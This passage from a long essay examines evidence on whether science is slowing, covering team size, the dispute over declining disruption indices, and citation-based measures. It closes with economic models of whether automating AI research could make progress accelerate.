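Credit-sharing is harder to rule out. If people had been adding names to papers that one person would otherwise have written alone, team papers should have become more like single-author papers and lost some of their citation advantage. But the advantage of two-author papers grew, from 1.30 times the citations of single-author papers in the 1950s to 1.74 times in the 1990s. The number of inventors per patent also rose, even though most inventors have less need than academics for a long list of publications.

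Mathematics is an exception, because the citation advantage of its teams fell from 2.54 to 1.67 as teamwork became common. Mathematicians may have started to share credit more freely, or the few who worked together in the 1950s may have done so only on unusually important problems.

### What Soviet mathematics can show

The most useful evidence on specialisation comes from the Soviet mathematics that reached the West after about 1990, because it changed what people needed to know but left equipment and rewards much the same. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that teams then grew most in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest.

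Suppose teams grew from 1.4 to 1.8 people in those subfields and from 1.4 to 1.6 elsewhere. Email, cheaper travel and pressure to publish would have affected both groups, so the extra 0.2 would be an estimate of how much the new knowledge increased team size. The comparison works only if team sizes in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

New knowledge could have led to larger teams without making mathematicians specialize more narrowly. Western mathematicians may have wanted collaborators who could read Russian or already knew the Soviet results, a need that would fade once the work had been translated and taught. Soviet mathematicians who emigrated also became potential collaborators, but teams grew outside the United States too, so immigration to America can't be the only cause. The study also measured team size, not how well teams worked, so it can't show whether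 collaboration fully made up for what each person no longer knew.

### Recent teams and narrower papers

Teams have kept growing. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth* estimates that they grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022 across six broad fields, or about 2.7% a year. In Wuchty and colleagues' data, scientific teams grew by about 1.4% a year from 1955 to 2000. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different fields and calculate averages differently.

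If specialisation caused the recent growth in team size, individual researchers should have become narrower over the same period. The 2026 study followed the earlier publications of about 1,300 established researchers and found no clear change. On a scale from 0 to 1, their breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014 (95% range −0.008 to +0.046). This is evidence against specialisation as the main cause, but it is not decisive because joint authorship can make narrow researchers look broad.

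The same study found that experience in a paper's subfield was associated with more citations, whereas breadth made no clear difference. Among otherwise typical researchers with more experience in the subfield, the estimated citation score was 0.62 for narrow specialists and 0.67 for broad ones. Among those with less experience, the scores were 0.45 and 0.48. Average citations don't show who makes the rare great discoveries, but they give little sign that narrow experts do worse in ordinary research.

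Larger teams account for part of the narrowing the study found in individual papers' topics. After adjusting for team size, the measured fall in a paper's breadth between 2010–2014 and 2023–2025 shrinks from 0.059 to 0.037 in engineering and from 0.042 to 0.030 in medicine. If teams had grown mainly to connect distant subjects, larger teams should have written broader papers. It seems more likely that people are dividing up the work on a single focused problem, although a chemist, a statistician and a surgeon who study one disease together would also produce a paper on one topic.

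## Are major advances becoming rarer or less disruptive?

Ages and team sizes don't measure how much researchers discover. To find out whether major advances are becoming rarer, researchers have to count them or judge their size. Most have tried to do this with citations, though one survey asked scientists which of two discoveries mattered more.

### The reported fall in disruption

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the disruption index for about 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. The index runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more disruptive work. They counted citations from the first five years after publication. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls in the index among papers and among patents.

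| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers in the physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents in computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The scores fell fastest in the early years, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Park and colleagues also found a decline among Nobel-winning papers and papers in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which suggests that an increase in poor papers doesn't fully explain the falling average.

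They looked for signs of the same change in the wording of paper titles. In the 1950s, common verbs included "produce", "determine" and "measure". By 2010, "improve", "enhance" and "associate" had replaced them. The ratio of different words to total words in titles also fell by 76.5% to 88%, depending on the field. This ratio is weaker evidence because it tends to fall as the number of titles grows, since most words in a new title have already appeared in older ones.

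Park and colleagues attribute the decline partly to scientists and inventors using a narrower range of earlier work. Over time, authors cited less varied work, cited themselves more often and cited older papers, and all three habits were associated with less disruptive work. This would fit the burden of knowledge, since people who can't keep up with a growing literature may rely on the part they already know.

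They think fishing out is a less likely cause, because different fields are unlikely to have used up their easy discoveries at similar rates. But a fault in how databases recorded old papers could also have lowered every field's scores at about the same time.

### Papers with no recorded references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that faults in the data drive the measured decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show that later papers cite the same sources. Every later paper that cites the original then counts as +1, so even one citation gives the original a disruption score of exactly 1. It therefore scores higher than Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.62 in Park's data.

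A small change in the number of such records can greatly change the average. Suppose papers with references score 0.02 on average in every year. If 30% of the records from 1945 lack references, the average for that year is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314

If only 2% of the records from 2010 lack them, the average is about 0.04. The index has dropped by 87%, even though scientists' work is no less disruptive.

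In Park and colleagues' data, 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents had the maximum score. The published charts of how often each score occurred omitted them because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values, but the calculated averages included them.

When Holst and colleagues removed all the papers with a score of 1 from Web of Science, the commercial database behind the main result, the decline in papers almost disappeared. The decline in patents shrank substantially but remained. This correction is crude because it also removes any paper that has references if the later papers citing it never cite those references. For patents, and for papers in a free database called SciSciNet, Holst and colleagues could see how many references each record listed, so they could remove only the records with none. This had a similar effect.

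They also checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents, chosen at random from those with no recorded references and a score of 1. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Because records without references were also more common in older data, they concluded that the measured decline mainly reflects improvements in record-keeping.

Park's team tried to adjust for changes in citation habits, but Holst and colleagues explain why two of the checks missed this problem. One was a regression that assumed each extra reference had the same effect on the score, although the score can drop sharply between no references and one. When Holst and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable for having no references, the share of variation the model explained rose from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents.

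The other check compared real citations with randomly shuffled ones. The shuffling kept each paper's number of references, so a paper with no references still scored 1. The average score fell over time in the shuffled data too.

### How much of the decline survives

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains under the critics' own model. When they ran the regression with the extra variable on their original data, the predicted score fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines were statistically significant. Park and colleagues point out that Holst's team also found significant declines but didn't discuss them.

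With millions of papers, though, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. The raw averages in the table fell by 0.36 to 0.48 for papers and by 0.24 to 0.35 for patents. About a fifth of the decline in papers and roughly half of the decline in patents remain after the model's adjustments. The model also adjusts for other things, such as the number of references, so missing references may not account for all of the difference between the raw and adjusted declines.

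Park and colleagues consider a fall of 0.082 large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). A rise of the same size would also move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. But I expect both comparisons exaggerate the size of the fall.

Percentile ranks magnify small differences in score, as they did in the dispute over team size. The gap between Nobel-winning and ordinary papers may be small because the index is a poor way to identify great work.

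The disputed records also greatly affect the average of 0.040. Papers with a score of 1 make up 4.3% of the Web of Science data, so they contribute 0.043 to the average. If both figures cover the same papers, the remaining papers average slightly below zero.

The reply is stronger on the weaknesses of SciSciNet. Park and colleagues matched most of its records to another database and found that a fifth weren't research. These non-research records included millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Works of these kinds don't have references. The share of non-research records fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself make records without references rarer over time. Park's team had kept only research articles in its own data, where records without references were about a third as common as in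 SciSciNet.

But this objection doesn't affect the Web of Science result, where removing the papers with a score of 1 also eliminated most of the decline. Park and colleagues looked up the critics' 100 sampled papers there and found 48, of which 45 had their references properly listed. This shows that Web of Science keeps references that SciSciNet loses, but not that Web of Science's own records without references are correct, because the sample didn't come from those records. Checking a few hundred of the 972,161 papers against the originals would be a better test.

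Park and colleagues say they deliberately included papers without references because some founded new areas of research. Their examples include the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, and Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography. These are good reasons not to discard every such paper, but they don't justify giving all of them the maximum score, including brief notes that almost nobody used.

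The two teams also disagree about the shuffled citations. Park and colleagues point out that shuffling preserves the number of later papers that cite only a work's sources, so the full index should fall in both the real and the shuffled data. Without this number, the index fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data. But it stayed flat at about 1, its maximum, because shuffling almost never produces a paper that cites both a work and one of its sources. This comparison therefore can't show whether longer reference lists lowered the index in the real data.

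A more useful test in the reply leaves out papers without references. In SciSciNet, the average paper's disruption ranking still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, the age of cited work rose by 13.2 points and team size by 28. Missing references can't explain the fall in disruption as easily, but longer reference lists might. The Economist reports that when Petersen and colleagues allowed for longer lists, they found that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park's team had made its own adjustments for list length in 2023 and still found a decline.

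Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 other studies that report falling disruption. Many use the same index or databases, so they aren't independent confirmations, but some use text or records of products instead of citations. A few of the studies found rising disruption in young fields such as fetal surgery, which would be surprising if better record-keeping lowered every score.

### Where the dispute stands

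*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, from calling data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline in 2024 to saying only that they "can partially drive" it. VUB (2026), the Brussels university that led the critique, still maintains that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

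Park's team accepts that the plotting bug hid the highest scores, but says it affected two panels of a supplementary figure and none of the calculations. In a statement from INSEAD, the business school where Park works, his co-author Russell Funk says the question now is why disruptiveness is declining, not whether it is.

Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because the Web of Science licence prevented Park's team from sharing its records. Holst told The Economist that his group had reconstructed the analysis, and Funk replied that it had done so improperly. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) cite the dispute as a reason to use open data, and criticise *Nature* for taking three years to publish the critique. In late October, in *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) wrote that the dispute was not fully resolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

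The reported fall of more than 90% in the disruptiveness of papers looks badly exaggerated. A much smaller decline may be real, and the evidence for one is stronger for patents than for papers. It is less clear what such a decline would mean. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Funk himself, quoted by Curry, would welcome measures that don't use citations, because citations are an indirect measure of the ideas that interest researchers.

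### New foundations and reusable tools

One difficulty is that authors can cite a work without its sources for very different reasons. The work may have started a new line of research that made the older papers irrelevant. Or the authors may have used it only as a tool, as when a biologist cites a statistics package and has no interest in the mathematics behind it.

Hongbo Fang and James Evans, in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, separate these cases by looking at what else the later paper cites:

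- A citation is foundational if the later paper also cites more of the papers that built on the work than of the work's own sources.
- It is extensional if the later paper cites more of the sources than of the papers that built on the work.
- It is generalising if the later paper cites neither.

A paper's score on each index is the share of its citations that fall into that class.

| Average share of citations | 1950 | 1990 |
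|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| Extensional | 0.536 | 0.762 |
| Generalising | 0.405 | 0.214 |

After 1990 the generalising share recovered, from 0.218 in 1991 to 0.382 in 2024, while the other two kinds declined. Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has moved from within fields to the connections between them. They suggest the internet may have helped by letting people find and reuse work from distant subjects.

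About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive are generalising. A finding that small teams or young scientists are more disruptive may therefore mean that they make more reusable tools, start more new lines of research, or both. The foundational index is the better guide to great discoveries because it identifies Nobel-winning papers more reliably than the disruption index does.

By that measure, the foundational share fell by more than half between 1950 and 1990, which is less reassuring than the conclusion about innovation moving between fields. The rise in generalising work comes partly from a growing number of reviews, datasets and software packages, which can be extremely useful without being major discoveries.

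Missing references could have distorted the early figures here too. A paper with no recorded references can't receive an extensional citation, so if the data included such papers, the extensional share would have risen as the records improved. The increase in generalising citations after 1991 goes in the opposite direction, so better records don't explain it.

### A smaller share or a smaller number?

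Even an undisputed fall in average disruption wouldn't show that disruptive discoveries had become rarer. The average could fall if, for example, a field published ten times as many papers as it once did but the same number of highly disruptive ones.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Highly disruptive papers, each scoring 0.8 | 500 | 500 |
| Share that are highly disruptive | 5% | 0.5% |
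| Average score, if all other papers score 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The average has fallen by 90%, but the field still gets 500 highly disruptive papers a year.

Park and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2023. The yearly number of papers with scores above 0.25 changed little, although the total number of papers grew enormously. If the early counts include papers that scored highly only because a database had lost their references, the true number of highly disruptive papers may have risen.

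Whether a falling share of disruptive papers is bad news depends on why the number of papers grew. If the field in the example needed ten times as many researchers to write the extra papers, each disruptive paper now takes ten times as much effort, and research productivity has fallen. If the same researchers divided their results into more papers, productivity has not changed.

According to the Hindustan Times, disruptive papers make up a smaller share of research in America and Japan than in China and India, but a country with a smaller share can still produce more disruptive papers in total.

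Park and colleagues suggest that science may have a fixed capacity for highly disruptive work, in which case extra funding might not produce more of it. But the fields that produce such work have changed considerably over time, so the researchers also think that how much of it appears may depend on what scientists and funders choose to pursue.

### Crowded fields

Researchers' limited attention could explain why more papers don't bring more disruption. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well known. The list of most cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely ever to join it.

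Chu and Evans argue that readers and reviewers with too much to read have little time to understand an unfamiliar idea. Someone who reads 200 papers a year covers 20% of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.4% of one that publishes 50,000. Authors then cite famous papers, and many new ideas share the little attention that remains.

Crowding is a different obstacle from fishing out, because good ideas may be as plentiful as before but go unnoticed. It also suggests a different remedy, such as rewarding scientists for publishing fewer papers. But the evidence doesn't establish that crowding causes the stagnation. Fields may grow large after their main discoveries, when plenty of routine work remains, and their most cited papers may stay at the top because nobody has found anything better.

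### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

For their 2018 article *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen used scientists' judgments instead of citations. They asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was the more important contribution to scientific understanding. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade in which it was made, then scored each decade by how often its discoveries won against those of other decades.

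Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of general relativity and quantum mechanics, above those from every decade between the 1940s and the 1980s. In chemistry and in medicine, later discoveries were rated slightly higher than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen stopped at the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won prizes. They concluded that the best discoveries had become at most slightly more important while spending on science had grown enormously, so each major discovery cost far more.

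Physicists may favour older discoveries because they learned them as students, and because later researchers have had more time to build on them. Researchers have had half a century longer to build on the discovery of the neutron in 1932 than on a discovery of the 1980s. The results in chemistry and medicine suggest that this bias doesn't always determine which discoveries scientists favour, though later discoveries in those fields may have been better by enough to overcome it.

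The survey also can't show how many major discoveries scientists made, because the number of prizes is limited. If a field went from three prize-worthy discoveries a decade to thirty of the same quality, the winners would look no better than before. But if discoveries varied in quality, a committee choosing from more of them should have found better winners. The winners in physics got no better, which is some evidence against a large increase in great discoveries there, provided committees can recognise the best work and physicists judge old and new discoveries by the same standard.

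## Which of these obstacles would automated research face?

Automated research, in which AI systems choose or carry out most of the steps, would avoid some of the obstacles that slow human scientists. A trained AI model is a set of files, so its developer can copy it, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. This undermines the premise behind Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge", that each newcomer has to learn a field from the beginning. But copying a model doesn't shorten a clinical trial or make an undiscovered drug easier to find.

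| Proposed cause | Where the limit lies | Would automated research face it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific population grows older | People | No |
| Each person needs years of study | People | Much less, though every new model needs training |
| One person masters a small part of a field | People | Much less |
| Posts and grants come late | Institutions | Partly, since AI systems also need computers and laboratories |
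| Scientists made the easier discoveries first | Problems | Yes |
| Experiments are slow or data are scarce | Problems | Yes |
| Someone has to check the results | Both | Yes |

The growth model in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) has separate parameters for some of these causes: how much existing knowledge one researcher can use, how easily researchers form teams, and how strongly fishing out makes discoveries harder. AI could improve the first two without changing the third.

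Removing one obstacle may therefore have a modest effect. In the earlier example of Benjamin Jones's growth formula, removing the burden of knowledge raises growth from 0.375% to 0.5% a year, and removing fishing out as well raises it to 0.75%.

Training AI also costs money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. However, a developer pays to train each model only once, no matter how many copies it runs, whereas every human student has to be trained separately.

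### Can AI lift the burden of knowledge?

Optimists about automated research start from the idea that discoveries combine existing knowledge. A team can combine ten ideas in 1,023 ways, and 50 ideas in more than a million billion ways. People can examine only a tiny fraction of these. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue that AI could transform research by predicting which combinations are worth examining.

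They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each to get the total:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

In drug discovery, a team might ask how to block a faulty protein, identify a family of molecules that could do it, and choose which ones to test in a laboratory. Suppose one in 1,000 of the molecules tested works. If better predictions raise this to one in 100, the same number of tests yields ten times as many successes. Better choices can therefore partly make up for slow experiments, but once every candidate works, only faster or cheaper tests can raise productivity further.

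Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, also thinks AI could overcome a limit on human creativity. People search near what they already know, and they face a growing penalty when they move into unfamiliar fields. Large language models are trained on text from nearly every field, so one model has far more ideas to combine than a person does, and each attempt costs little.

However, the most successful discovery tools that Jones described in April 2026 were specialised. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the shapes of proteins. The success of these tools is evidence that computers can search a large number of possibilities well, but not that knowing many fields at once produces great discoveries.

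General models also make mistakes, which matter more in research than in an exam. A student who answers 98% of the questions correctly gets an excellent mark, but a project with 50 steps that must all be right has only about a 36% chance of succeeding if each step has a 98% chance of being right.

Someone therefore has to check the work, and Jones points out that people find this hardest outside their own expertise. If a model's result combines chemistry, statistics and immunology, a narrow specialist can check only part of it. The burden of knowledge would then return at the checking stage, because the laboratory would need a team of specialists to confirm the result. Machines could remove this obstacle only if they could reliably check each other's work, or if the result came with a test that anyone could run.

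Agrawal and his co-authors expect human judgment to remain necessary where data are sparse, for instance in deciding which anomaly in physics deserves a new theory. In the April 2026 slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl mentions a test suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge available in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Oettl says current AI can't do. Agrawal and his co-authors assume, rather than derive from their model, that judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years, and they accept that AI may eventually acquire it.

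AI could slow discovery in some circumstances. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model AI as condensing existing knowledge, which people then combine into new ideas. Condensing saves people effort, but it can also remove details that would later have proved valuable. In their model, AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but at levels in between, faster progress in AI can reduce innovation. This result is theoretical, not measured. It also assumes that people do the final combining, so a system that worked directly from the full literature might avoid the problem.

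### How much can one slow step hold back?

A project moves at the pace of its slowest necessary steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) calculates how much this limits AI. His main example combines the productivity of each task using a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lowest values. If half of a project's tasks have a productivity of 1 and the other half become infinitely productive, the mean rises only to 2.

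Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on tasks that machines do, and those tasks also take a third of its time. If they become free and instantaneous, the remaining work takes two-thirds as long as the whole project did. The laboratory can also spend 1.5 times as much on that work, which speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. Progress is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. More generally, the greatest possible increase is

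1 / *r*²

where *r* is the share of the original budget that went on tasks AI can't take over.

| Tasks that become free and instantaneous | Share left (*r*) | Greatest increase in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |
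| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 times |

The first four results are Jones's. The last two come from applying the same formula to a laboratory that still needs telescopes, centrifuges or other equipment that intelligence can't replace. If this equipment stays the same, the greatest increase falls from 225 times to 18. Even if AI did all the human work perfectly, progress would be at most 36 times as fast.

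These numbers depend on how strongly tasks hold each other back. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which studied hundreds of fields in science and technology and found that the harmonic mean described the typical one well. They estimated this from differences between people, though, and machines might combine differently. Jones also cites the history of research tools, where computers can do in seconds a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

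This history supports his argument about tools that do a few tasks. It is weaker evidence about a system that could also choose the question, design the study and write it up. In his model, progress can become ten times as fast only if AI takes over about half of the tasks that people now do. Beyond that point, having AI take over more tasks helps more than having it do better at the ones it already does.

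The limits also vary between fields. According to Oettl's slides, software developers can do nearly every stage on a computer, including testing, while makers of drugs and chips need physical processes. AI research is largely software research, so it is one of the fields where automation could advance fastest. But its experiments can also become a bottleneck because they use a lot of computing power.

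Bottlenecks appear again when discoveries reach the wider economy. Benjamin Jones draws on his work with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, in which slowly improving sectors hold back total growth. *AI in Science* reports a recent calculation by Charles Jones that if AI did all cognitive work perfectly, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by only 50%. In a related model by Charles Jones and Tonetti, automation raises output above a steady-growth baseline by just 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40.

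Growth does eventually accelerate in that model, as machines take over more of the slow tasks. Even a modest acceleration would make a large difference over time. According to Benjamin Jones, raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times as high at the old rate.

### A surge that fades

Sceptics can also point out that societies have already tried adding researchers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this as a complication for the view that many AI researchers would bring faster growth. Bloom and his co-authors found that American research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth declined somewhat.

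The idea equation, growth rate of *A* = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−θ), shows what a sudden increase in research effort *S* would do to technology *A*. As before, λ is the effect of extra effort and θ is how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 1 and AI increases research effort tenfold, after which effort stays constant. Growth immediately becomes ten times as fast, then slows as technology advances, and returns to its original rate when *A*^θ reaches ten times its starting value.

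With a θ of about 3, close to Bloom's estimate for the whole American economy, growth falls back to its original rate once technology has roughly doubled. With his estimates for corn, this happens after yields have risen by 40% to 70%. For computer chips, with a θ of 0.2, growth stays above its original rate until technology has improved 100,000-fold. The same increase in effort could therefore speed up growth for much longer in some fields than in others.

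The historical record therefore supports the sceptics on one point, that a single increase in effort has only a temporary effect on growth wherever θ is positive. It doesn't settle what would happen if effort kept rising because of the technology itself. This could happen with AI because better AI, unlike better corn, might do some of the research needed to improve it further.

### The condition for self-sustaining progress

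Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and research effort rises in proportion to the technology. This might happen if software that is twice as efficient let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then *S* = *mA*, where *m* is a constant, and substituting this into the idea equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *a* × (*mA*)^λ × *A*^(−θ) = *a* × *m*^λ × *A*^(λ−θ)

Each improvement supplies more researchers, which raises growth by an amount that depends on λ, but also leaves harder problems, which lowers growth by an amount that depends on θ. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than θ, slows if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal.

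With a λ of 0.6 and a θ of 0.4, each doubling of technology multiplies growth by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If θ is 0.8 instead, each doubling multiplies growth by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87. The table shows how this difference accumulates when technology is initially improving fast enough to double every year.

| λ = 0.6 and | Growth after one doubling | Growth after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
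|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.4 | 1.15 times the original | 4 times the original | 5.4 years |
| θ = 0.6 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 years |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.87 times the original | One-quarter of the original | 21.6 years |

If the exponents never changed, the first case would reach an infinite level of technology in about seven years, because each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. No real technology can do that, so eventually θ would have to rise or λ fall. The condition is more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up at a given time than for predicting where it ends.

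In the slowing case, progress continues without limit, but its percentage rate declines. Ten doublings, however slow, still make the technology about 1,000 times as good. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, but it could achieve a lot without one.

### What happens if computing is fixed?

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Suppose that research effort combines AI researchers, *N*, with experimental computing, *E*:

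*S* = *N*^(1−*q*) × *E*^*q*

where *q* is the weight of computing. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to technology but computing is fixed, effort grows only as *A*^(1−*q*). The condition for acceleration becomes

λ(1 − *q*) > θ

This condition is harder to satisfy. With λ at 0.6 and θ at 0.4, progress accelerates only if *q* is less than a third.

| Weight of fixed computing (*q*) | Effect of each doubling of technology on growth |
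|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 times |
| 1/3 | No change |
| 1/2 | 0.93 times |
| 1 | 0.76 times |

The last row also describes the case where extra researchers are useless without extra computers, so effort stops rising. In other fields, a fixed supply of laboratory animals, telescope time or clinical trial patients would have the same effect.

It isn't clear which row best describes AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so experiments are an important input. They also cite an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure how well extra researchers can replace computing.

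Extra algorithms might be useless without extra computing for another reason. In a deliberately extreme example from Cunningham's appendix, an AI system's capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. There is evidence that past algorithms have indeed helped large systems more than small ones. That could be a fact about the problem, or it could reflect what researchers chose to look for while they had ever more computing. If computing stopped growing, they might concentrate on algorithms that worked well without it.

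The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in the same paper. AI companies can use rising revenue to buy more chips, and better AI might help design them. More and better chips could sustain acceleration even if software research alone could not, but factories and power stations take time to build, so this feedback would probably be slower than feedback from software research.

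### Estimates for AI research

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought restates the condition using a number that researchers might estimate from data, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. During steady growth, this number equals λ/θ. If λ is 0.6, it is 1.5 when θ is 0.4 and 0.75 when θ is 0.8. If research effort rises in proportion to software, progress accelerates when the number is above 1.

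Cunningham's team cites work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI on past returns to software research. That work suggests that software progress wouldn't have accelerated with a constant number of researchers, which would put θ above zero. It doesn't settle whether better AI would do enough extra research to overcome a positive θ.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think that it could. They consider two reasons it might not: training a new system takes months, and experiments need a great deal of computing. They find possible ways around both but do not establish that these would work.

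In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated the size of such an acceleration. They thought it about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, including gains from more computing as well as better software. They describe their model as extremely basic and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

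The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is more recent and uses some data from AI companies. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They assumed that λ/θ is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

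Cunningham's team compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The team therefore judges that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

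The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because it comes from engineers judging their own work. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on experiments.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates of that rate. The table recalculates the threshold for each estimate, keeping the other values the same.

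| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied λ/θ | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate puts the threshold below the 9% calculated from the engineers' answers, which reverses the conclusion. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If inputs had also grown tenfold a year, λ/θ would return to 1, so these figures can't rule out either answer.

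Feedback below the threshold would still speed up research. At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by almost half. If companies also kept adding people and computers at a steady rate, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback.

A measured acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use 50 units of computing, and AI is good at improving only the second. Reducing that part to almost nothing lowers the total from 100 units to about 50, after which further work on it achieves little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may work fast at first and then run out of fruit. The agent could likewise exhaust the improvements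 it is able to find, a limited form of fishing out.

Data might also run short. One view is that most gains attributed to better algorithms came from better data, in which case more AI researchers would help only if they could produce or improve data themselves. Another view is that better algorithms get more from the data already available. How much AI progress can happen without outside help depends partly on which view is right.

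Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call their calculation "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They discuss several of these possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What carries over from human research

The ages of Nobel laureates are weak evidence about automated research. If scientists make great discoveries later because they study for longer, the delay has little bearing on an AI system whose copies all start with the same training. Delays caused by a shortage of university posts also have little bearing on it. If great discoveries come later because experiments now take decades to build, an AI system that needs those experiments will also have to wait.

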